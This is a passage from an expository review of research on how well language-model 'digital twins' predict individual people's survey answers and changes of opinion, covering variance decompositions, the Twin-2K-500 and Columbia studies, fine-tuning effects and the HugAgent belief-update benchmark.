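The Columbia twins' correlations may be weak because the twins missed something real about each person, or because people answer partly at random, which would leave little to predict. Ahn and colleagues separated these explanations using questions that the same people had answered twice. They then measured how much of the predictable part of people's answers existing simulations had captured.

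### Three splits of an answer

Suppose that Dana rates three activities from 0 to 100.

| | Hiking | Museums | Karaoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's answer | 75 | 45 | 60 |
| Item mean | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Deviation | +15 | −5 | +20 |
| Noise | −5 | +5 | 0 |
| Stable signal | +20 | −10 | +20 |
| General tendency | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Question-specific difference | +10 | −20 | +10 |

The first split divides Dana's answer into the item mean and her deviation from it. The second divides the deviation into noise and a stable signal, which would be the same if she answered again next month. The third divides the stable signal into a general tendency and a part specific to each question. Dana's stable signal averages +10 across the three questions, so she tends to rate things higher than other people do. Allowing for that tendency, she likes hiking and karaoke more than most people do and museums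 much less.

Nobody can see the noise in a single answer, but two rounds of answers from many people reveal how large it typically is. If the noise on the two occasions is independent, the two sets of deviations have only the stable signal in common, and the correlation between them is

stable variance ÷ (stable variance + noise variance).

For 49 questions in Twin-2K-500, which participants answered twice about four weeks apart, this correlation was 0.612. The stable signal therefore makes up 61.2% of the variance in deviations, and the rest is noise. The correlation doesn't need to be squared because both sets of answers contain noise. The most a predictor could explain without foreseeing the noise is 61.2% of the variance. Of those 61.2 percentage points, 54.8 are question-specific and 6.4 are general.

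Question-specific differences can be shared by a group of people. If conservatives support some policies more than average and others less, these differences cancel out in their general tendency. The whole pattern then counts as question-specific, even though knowing that someone is conservative is enough to predict it.

### What the twins recovered

The Twin-2K-500 twins, built with GPT-4.1-mini, explained 5.28% of the variance in deviations, or about 9% of the 61.2% that could be explained. The table compares how much of each part of the stable signal the twins recovered with how much people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered. The twins never received those earlier answers.

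| | General tendency | Question-specific differences |
|---|---|---|
| Size, in points of variance | 6.4 | 54.8 |
| Share recovered by the twins | 32% | 10% |
| Share recovered by the person's earlier answer | 88% | 58% |

Most of what the twins missed was therefore stable variation, not noise. Averaging several of a person's earlier answers would recover more than 58%, because each earlier answer contains noise too. But a twin can't be expected to reach 58%, since twins are meant to answer questions that the person has never been asked.

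Participants answered the questions in the 19 Columbia studies only once, so Ahn and colleagues had to assume that the same 61.2% was stable there. On that assumption, the best version of those twins recovered 9.0% of the question-specific differences. If only 40% were stable, the share would be about 16%, and the twins would still have missed most of them.

### Why the item mean won in all four datasets

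Ahn and colleagues also scored GPT-3's predictions of four answers in a 2016 American election survey. They scored a small open-weight model as well, trained by other researchers on 170 social science experiments and tested on 40 others. Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, but the studies define it differently, so scores are comparable only within a row. Spread is the typical standard deviation of the predictions for a question, as a share of the standard deviation of the human answers.

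| Dataset | Accuracy, model | Accuracy, item means | Variance in deviations explained | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia studies | 75.80 | 76.91 | 4.44% | 0.63 |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.65 | 75.56 | 5.28% | 0.58 |
| Election survey | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.77% | 0.99 |
| 40 experiments | 71.36 | 73.30 | 1.83% | 0.49 |

Predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate in every dataset. It may seem odd that predictions containing some information about individuals lose to predictions containing none, but the spread explains it. If the predictions are right on average, their mean squared error, as a multiple of the item-mean baseline's, is

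1 + k² − 2rk,

where k is the spread of the predictions and r is their correlation with people's real deviations. This is below 1 only if k is less than 2r. For Twin-2K-500, r is 0.23, so a spread above 0.46 does more harm than good, and the actual spread was 0.58. The spread was too large in the other three datasets as well. GPT-3's predictions for the election survey had the strongest correlation, 0.33, but varied almost as much as real answers did. (The calculation is approximate, because the accuracy scores use absolute errors and the models' averages were also off.)

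Predictions can thus be less accurate than the item mean and still contain information about individuals. The swap test confirms that the Columbia twins' predictions did, since the explained variance fell from 4.44% to almost nothing. Their predictions varied from person to person more than that information justified, whereas the usual complaint is that twins vary too little.

### Ten policy questions and the rest

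The 10% average for question-specific differences in Twin-2K-500 combines two sets of questions with very different results. In one set, participants rated their own support for ten policies and then estimated what percentage of the public supported each one. The other set contains the remaining 29 questions, most of which came from experiments in which each participant saw one of several versions. The table shows the two sets separately, and each figure is a percentage of the variance in deviations within its set.

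| Questions | Stable question-specific differences | Recovered by the twins | Recovered by earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for ten policies | 55.7 | 13.4 | 38.8 |
| Estimates of public support | 33.9 | 1.5 | 15.8 |
| Other 29 questions | 49.7 | 0.4 | 25.6 |

On the policy questions, the twins recovered roughly a quarter of the stable differences between people. On the other 29 questions they recovered less than a hundredth, although people differed nearly as much on those questions and their own earlier answers predicted their later ones fairly well. The personas included party and political ideology, which bear directly on whether someone supports a policy. It is harder to think of a personality item or demographic fact that bears on how someone answers a particular puzzle about judgement.

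The middle row concerns beliefs about what other people believe, a classic subject of theory-of-mind research. The twins were much worse at predicting these beliefs than at predicting participants' own opinions. But the two sets of questions used different answer scales, which may explain part of the difference.

The election survey shows a similar contrast. GPT-3 explained 21% of the variation in people's ideology and 19% in their party identification, but 5% in their interest in politics and almost none in their patriotism.

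### Missing information or unused information?

A twin may fail because its persona lacks the relevant facts or because the model doesn't use them. To see how much relevant information the records contained, Ahn and colleagues used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps its weights small to avoid fitting noise. For each question, they trained the regression to predict participants' deviations from the answers in their records, then used it to predict the deviations of people left out of the training.

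The regression explained 15.35% of the variance in Twin-2K-500 and 9.00% in the Columbia studies, compared with the twins' 5.28% and 4.44%. The records therefore held two to three times as much usable information as the models extracted. But the regression was fitted to hundreds of other people's answers to the same question, which the twins did not have, so they had to rely on general knowledge alone to identify which of a person's 500 answers matter.

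Even with this advantage, the regression explained only a quarter of the stable signal in Twin-2K-500. A more flexible method might explain more, but the decision trees that Peng and colleagues trained for the Columbia studies did no better. The trees' correlation stayed below 0.29, or about 8% of the variance. The models therefore seem to have left information unused, and the records probably lacked much of what makes people differ on these questions.

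Richer personas improved predictions, although the paper's title says they "fail". In the Columbia studies, GPT-4.1 explained 0.10% of the variance with no persona, 2.19% with demographic facts and 4.44% with the full record. Demographic facts alone recovered most of the question-specific differences that the full record did (3.11 points compared with 4.31), which supports the point that these differences are partly patterns shared by groups. Demographic facts recovered none of people's general tendency, while the full record added 1.55 points.

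Changing the model made little difference. In the Columbia studies, GPT-5, DeepSeek and two Gemini models explained between 2.19% and 3.44%, less than GPT-4.1 at its best. In Twin-2K-500, excluding the fine-tuned model, seven other combinations of model, prompt and format gave between 3.87% and 6.21%. These models are all older than the Claude Opus 5.5 that Park's team used, so today's best models might recover more.

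The form of the persona may also matter. Ye and colleagues point out that summarising interviews barely reduced accuracy in one project, while in another a summary of the Twin-2K-500 records did worse than the full transcript. They infer that how the information is organised matters as well as how much there is. The Columbia results are a reason to be cautious about any single comparison. With the model's randomness setting at zero, the full record beat a summary by 4.44% to 2.50%, but at the default setting the summary won by 3.69% to 3.05%.

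### What fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning models on human answers brought the spread of their predictions closer to that of a real population, but the models recovered less of the differences between individuals. For the Columbia studies, Peng and colleagues had trained GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier survey answers. The typical spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, while its recovery of question-specific differences fell from 4.31 points to 1.71. In Twin-2K-500, light fine-tuning reduced GPT-4.1-mini's recovery from 5.67 points to 0.52. The training also didn't bring the models' average answers closer to the human averages, and in the Columbia studies the typical gap grew from 8.6 points out of 100 to 20.3.

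Park and colleagues, however, raised the accuracy of the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B from 69.0% to 75.2% by fine-tuning it on participants' interviews and survey answers. Their training data included other people's answers to the questions they later tested, whereas the Columbia model had to answer new questions. The Columbia model also followed instructions less well after training, so part of its decline may reflect damage to the model rather than a general limit of fine-tuning. The comparison suggests that fine-tuning teaches a model how personal facts relate to answers to particular questions, and that this knowledge may not carry over to other questions.

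### Why simulations of interviewed Americans did better

Park and colleagues predicted individuals much better than the Columbia team did. Their best prompted simulations closed about two thirds of the gap in accuracy between guessing the most common answer and using people's own answers from a retest. The digital twins in Twin-2K-500 were less accurate than guessing the mean answer to each item. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

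The choice of measure explains part of the apparent conflict. The Columbia researchers reported encouraging results when they divided the twins' accuracy by retest consistency, but discouraging results when they used correlations across people. Peng and colleagues also point out that the high correlations in the interview study were calculated across questions.

A real difference remains after allowing for this. Always guessing the most common answer is the best a predictor can do if it treats everyone alike, and the interview-and-survey simulations beat that by 13.5 percentage points. Park and colleagues also report latent correlations, which researchers estimate one question at a time by treating the answer options as steps on an underlying continuous scale. On questions with ordered options, the latent correlation with people's answers was 0.64 for the simulations and 0.76 for people's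 own retests. In Twin-2K-500, the corresponding ordinary correlations of deviations were 0.23 and 0.61. The two kinds of correlation aren't interchangeable, but the choice of formula is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

The choice of model explains little of the gain from personal information. The interviews' advantage over demographics was no larger with Opus 5.5 than with GPT-4o, which is older than GPT-4.1, the model used for the Columbia twins. Opus 5.5 may still account for some of the difference in overall accuracy.

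Using interviews does not explain the difference either, because Opus 5.5's accuracy was almost the same when it received survey answers instead of a transcript.

**The closeness of the persona to the questions** has the best support. Opus 5.5 read the personas of 200 participants and judged that the interview stated or implied the answer to 41% of the survey questions, while the person's other survey answers did so for 55%. Most of these answers were only implied by related facts or opinions, as when a view on gun legislation suggests a view on gun permits. The other survey answers stated the answer outright for 5.5% of questions, nearly always because one survey question closely repeated or depended on another. The more often interviews answered a question outright, the larger their advantage over survey answers tended to be on that question (a rank correlation of 0.51 across the 150 questions).

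Comparisons within each study, which hold the model and the persona fixed, support the same conclusion. The interviews contained little information about how people would choose in the economic games, and there the simulations did no better than predicting the average choice. The Twin-2K-500 twins predicted policy support far better than answers to the other questions.

Both teams also used decision trees, which have no general knowledge to draw on. In one study, trees trained on other participants' answers were right 72.6% of the time when given a person's demographics and remaining survey answers, compared with 59.3% for guessing the most common answer. On the new Columbia questions, trees trained on the full records achieved correlations below 0.29. A person's old answers were therefore much less useful for predicting the target questions in the Columbia study than in the other, whichever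 method was used.

The interviews also improved predictions on questions whose answers they neither stated nor clearly implied, so closeness, at least as Opus 5.5 judged it, does not fully explain the improvement.

**Familiar attitudes** could also be easier for a language model to predict than responses to new material, but this is mostly conjecture. The General Social Survey asks about subjects such as the death penalty and confidence in banks, and training text is full of people's opinions on them. A model may have learned from that text which opinions go together, without seeing any participant's answers. Consistent with this, Opus 5.5 with survey answers achieved about three quarters of the trees' improvement over guessing the most common answer on the General Social Survey, while the twins in Twin-2K-500 explained only about a third as much variance as the regression. But the two comparisons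 also used different models and measures.

The economic games and many of the experiments in Twin-2K-500 are famous, yet the models could hardly tell participants apart on them, so familiarity with a task is evidently not enough to predict how individuals will differ on it. A political subject isn't enough either, since Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on political questions than on others. Their studies covered matters such as reactions to people who donate to both parties, which someone's own party may predict less well.

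**Timing and noise** probably account for some of the remainder. Using survey answers from the same round as the answers to be predicted may have added about two points to the score of Park's combined simulations. People may also have answered the new Columbia questions less consistently. In Twin-2K-500, noise made up about a quarter of the variance in deviations on people's own policy support and nearly half on the other 29 questions. But noise alone would limit a perfect predictor to a correlation of 0.29 only if the stable share of the variance were about 8%, and it was about 52% even on those 29 questions.

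## Predicting how a particular person changes their mind

The simulations of survey respondents mostly tried to match answers people gave at one moment. But opinions shift when someone hears an argument or a proposal changes. A friend who dislikes street cameras might accept them if the police deleted the footage after two days, and predicting that requires knowing more than the friend's current view.

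*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark, built at MIT and other universities, that separates two abilities. Belief-state inference is predicting what a person thinks now, and belief-update prediction is predicting what the same person would think under new conditions. The results here come from the revised version, which Li and colleagues published at the EMNLP conference in 2026.

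### Two questions about surveillance cameras

The benchmark covers universal healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning rules that would allow taller apartment buildings. More than 120 people took part, and the team kept the 54 who passed its quality checks.

1. Participants rated their support for a policy from 1 to 10, and rated from 1 to 5 how much various reasons mattered to them.
2. They read hypothetical changes to the policy or its effects and gave new ratings for each.
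3. A chatbot interviewed them about their reasoning, collecting 8 to 20 answers.
4. A language model received a participant's details and interview and predicted the participant's answers.

This produced 1,742 test items, of which 356 concern present beliefs and 1,386 concern updates. One participant's interview about cameras illustrates both kinds.

- **Present belief.** Does this person think that more accurate and reliable technology has a positive or a negative effect on support for cameras? The participant had told the chatbot that people will oppose a system they can't trust, so the answer is "positive".
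- **Update.** What would this person think if footage were kept for only two days and checked only after problems? The participant rated support at 8 out of 10, the importance of privacy at 4 out of 5, and the importance of freedom at 1.

The first item requires little knowledge of the individual, since most people would presumably find reliable cameras easier to support. For the second, participants predict how they themselves would react. Nobody has changed their mind yet, and these predictions may be wrong.

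### How close the models came

| Predictor | Present beliefs | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 51.89% | 43.12% |
| "Global majority" | 65.77% | 58.18% |
| Best model | 77.56% | 68.61% |
| Participants' own retest | 84.84% | 85.66% |

The "global majority" baseline is presumably the most common answer for everyone. Measured from there, the best model closed 62% of the gap to the retest on present beliefs but only 38% on updates. Qwen2.5-32B had the best score on present beliefs, with a program that picked out the five most relevant interview answers and added them to the full interview. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on updates. GPT-5-mini scored 58.21% on updates, the same as the baseline. (The baseline's published average error, 2.54 points on a five-point scale, is larger than a success rate of 58% allows, so its figures may contain a mistake.)

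The retest figures come from only 13 people, in a second session 14 days later. The 95% interval for their consistency on updates is 80.9% to 90.4%, and every model's interval falls below that range. For present beliefs the intervals overlap, so the models may be closer to the limit than the table suggests.

The scoring of updates is also generous. A prediction counts as correct if it is within two points on the ten-point scale or one point on the five-point scale. For the participant who chose 8, any prediction from 6 to 10 would be correct. When Li and colleagues required an exact match, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell to 27%, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 36%. However, the models' disadvantage doesn't depend on the tolerance. Their average errors ranged from 1.17 to 1.57 points, compared with 0.68 when people were retested.

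More seriously, the results table has no baseline that predicts no change. If the same participant had rated cameras at 7 before reading about the two-day limit, repeating the 7 would have counted as correct. An accuracy score for updates therefore doesn't separate knowing where someone starts from knowing how far they would move.

### The wrong topic and the wrong person

To find out what information the models were using, the team changed which interview the models received. One control gave the model the same person's interview about a different topic, and another gave it a different person's interview about the right topic.

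| Interview | GPT-4o, present | GPT-4o, updates | Qwen2.5-32B, present | Qwen2.5-32B, updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, same topic | 74.66% | 63.11% | 77.17% | 58.96% |
| Same person, another topic | 58.56% | 44.64% | 55.76% | 33.13% |
| Another person, same topic | 54.45% | 39.30% | 60.44% | 38.16% |
| None, demographics only | 58.49% | 39.83% | 50.92% | 32.12% |

A person's own interview about the topic in question clearly helped, and another person's interview was a poor substitute. But the person's own interview about a different topic was little more useful than demographics. It added 0.07 points to GPT-4o's accuracy on present beliefs and 4.8 points on updates, about a fifth of what the interview on the same topic added. For Qwen, another person's interview about the same topic was more useful than the person's own interview about a different one.

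Longer interviews helped the model predict present beliefs but not updates. Going from five interview answers to the full set raised accuracy on present beliefs by 5.2 points, from 71.1%, although the estimate is uncertain. Accuracy on updates stayed within one point of 66.2% whatever the length. In a test with 23 participants on the camera questions, the model did about as well when the team replaced everything after the first seven answers with unrelated exchanges about the weather. When the team removed those seven answers instead, accuracy fell sharply. In the transcript that Li and colleagues publish in full, the interview opens with questions about how far the person supports the policy and why, so the model may mainly learn from the early answers where the person stands.

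### Does a person reason the same way about every topic?

Li and colleagues conclude that the models match a question to associated remarks within a topic and do not build a model of the person that carries over to other topics. The results fit that explanation and at least two others.

People may reason differently about different subjects. Knowing why someone wants public health insurance may reveal little about whether they would accept a taller building next door. In that case, even a perfect model of the person would be less accurate if it had only an interview about the other topic. The retest measures how consistently people answer the same question, so it can't show how well their views on one topic predict their views on another. An informative ceiling on accuracy would come from people who read the same transcripts and make the same predictions, or from a statistical model trained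 on many people's answers about both topics.

Without the right interview, the models may also have lost information about how the person uses the rating scales, in addition to an understanding of the person. Five of the six update scores in the table for this condition are below random guessing. A predictor that only lacked information should do no worse than chance, so the models probably misjudged how participants use the scales, perhaps by expecting reasons to matter more than people said they did. The full context includes survey answers as well as the interview. If those answers show how someone rated the same policy and reasons before, the model could use them to correct such mistakes, and removing them would lower accuracy even for a model that understood the person's values. Giving the model the wrong interview together with the person's starting ratings on the right topic would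 help show whether accuracy fell because the model lost an understanding of the person or because it lost those ratings.

An interview on one topic can help a model predict the same person's views on another. Li and colleagues describe four participants for whom GPT-4o's overall score was highest with an interview on the same topic, lower with one on another topic and lowest with none. For one of them, accuracy on updates was 92% with the same-topic interview, 55% with the other and 8% with none. For another, it was 42% with the same-topic interview and 30% with either the other interview or none.

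One participant's transcripts show both why transfer can work and how it can fail. Fear of crime leads this person to oppose cheaper apartments and support police cameras. But the participant also wants as little government involvement in zoning as possible. A model that had learned only "distrusts government" from the zoning interview would wrongly predict opposition to the cameras, because it would not have learned that the distrust has an exception for policing.

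### Whether a person will move at all

The models were much better at predicting the direction of a change than at predicting whether there would be one. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right 49% of the time about whether a participant's rating would change. When both the real and the predicted rating changed, it was right about the direction 89% of the time. The corresponding figures for people's own retest were 80% and 97%. The benchmark's combined "directional accuracy" gives the first component a weight of only 30%, so GPT-4o still scored 77% on healthcare despite often being wrong about whether a rating would change.

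General reasoning may be enough to predict which way a person's opinion will move. For example, deleting footage after two days should make cameras more acceptable to almost anyone who minds them. Whether a given person minds enough to change their rating depends on the individual.

Li and colleagues call the models "change-averse" because the models tended to predict that people's views would stay the same when they in fact changed. Two studies of people who had a real opportunity to change their minds found the opposite.

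In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Participants rated a statement on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments about it and rated it again. Six language models then simulated each participant, using the participant's first rating, familiarity with the topic, demographics and personality scores. The models changed their ratings more often than people did, but when they did, the changes were smaller.

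*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) simulated 341 people who had rated political statements, seen other participants' ratings and had a chance to revise their own. Most of the 12 open-weight models moved towards the group more readily than people did, and their changes correlated only weakly with those of the people they represented. The correlation was weak partly because each model also had to guess the person's first rating. If the group's average is 3, for example, a person who starts at 4 and a simulation that starts at 2 will move in opposite directions when both conform.

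These results may differ from HugAgent's because participants were asked different things. A hypothetical condition changes the policy itself, so people have a natural reason to change their rating. A few comments or other people's ratings leave the proposal unchanged, so most people have little reason to change theirs. A model with the same moderate tendency to change its ratings in both situations would seem to change them too little in the first and too much in the second. No study has yet tested this explanation by giving the same people and models both kinds of task.

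### The starting point and the size of the change

In the study by Pohl and colleagues, the person's real first rating mattered far more than the rest of the persona. Five of the six models showed no significant overall bias in either direction when the persona included that rating. When it was left out, all six failed to reproduce the first ratings and then the second ones. Removing demographics, personality scores or both had no consistent effect in the three models tested.

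Low average bias doesn't show that a model predicts individuals well, because errors in opposite directions cancel. GPT-5-Mini had the smallest average bias of the six models, 0.01 points, but its typical error was the second largest, 0.82 points. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview had the smallest typical error, 0.64 points. The main results again don't include a baseline that predicts no change, so they don't show whether any model predicted a person's second rating better than the first rating alone would.

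The models also had to rank the three comments by how convincing the participant had found them. Their rankings were essentially unrelated to the participants' own, with average correlations between −0.04 and 0.02. People disagreed widely about which comments were convincing, while each model ranked much the same comments highest whichever person it was simulating. The models may therefore sometimes have predicted the right second rating without identifying what had influenced the person.

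Average effects can hide how unevenly people respond. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) recorded people's beliefs after every message in a persuasive conversation with GPT-5. They sorted the results into two groups. In one, 44 people ended up an average of 4 points out of 100 closer to GPT-5's side. In the other, 40 people moved an average of 44 points, mostly early on, and then drifted partly back. The overall average of about 23 points describes neither group well, but the sorting method would have produced two groups even if responses had varied smoothly.

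Ordinary prompted models did not reproduce these patterns convincingly, so Moore and colleagues built a simulator that keeps an explicit network of related beliefs. For example, the claim that social media make people stupid might be linked to the belief that short videos reduce attention spans. The simulator breaks each message into separate arguments and adjusts the beliefs each argument bears on. A language model rated how human the conversations looked, giving this simulator 81 out of 100, real people 80 and an ordinary prompted model 65. A simulator could score well on this measure without predicting how any particular person changes their mind.

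Group discussions pose a similar problem. *DEBATE* (2025) contains the private opinions of 2,788 people before and after discussions in groups of four. Language models playing the participants agreed with one another too quickly, though training them on human data reduced the discrepancy. *Belief Engine* applies to the same data an explicit rule that has one setting for how readily someone takes up evidence and another for how firmly they hold to their earlier view. The rule best reconstructed the opinions of people who ended up where the arguments they heard pointed. It was less accurate for people who didn't change their minds or who moved against the arguments, and a forecaster would need to know in advance who those people were.

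### Change over days and years

Some apparent changes of mind are only noise. In a survey that *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) uses for comparison, people who answered the same questions ten days apart switched sides in 8.1% of cases. Respondents simulated by standard methods with a Qwen model switched in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases between two independent answers. Anyone who used those simulations as a forecast would mistake noise for changes of opinion. A new method lowered the rate to 7.4%, close to the human figure, but a simulation can match that rate without correctly predicting which people will switch.

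Errors can also build up when a simulation runs for several rounds. Pohl and colleagues note that each round's predicted opinions become the next round's starting points, so a simulation that begins with people's real views may soon lose the information that made it accurate. They call this "simulation drift", though they tested only one round.

To predict someone's views over years, a predictor would also have to allow for changes in that person's circumstances. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) tests forecasts on an American study that surveyed people in six waves between 1986 and 2019 about social, economic and psychological influences on their lives. It calls such long-term prediction an unsolved problem.
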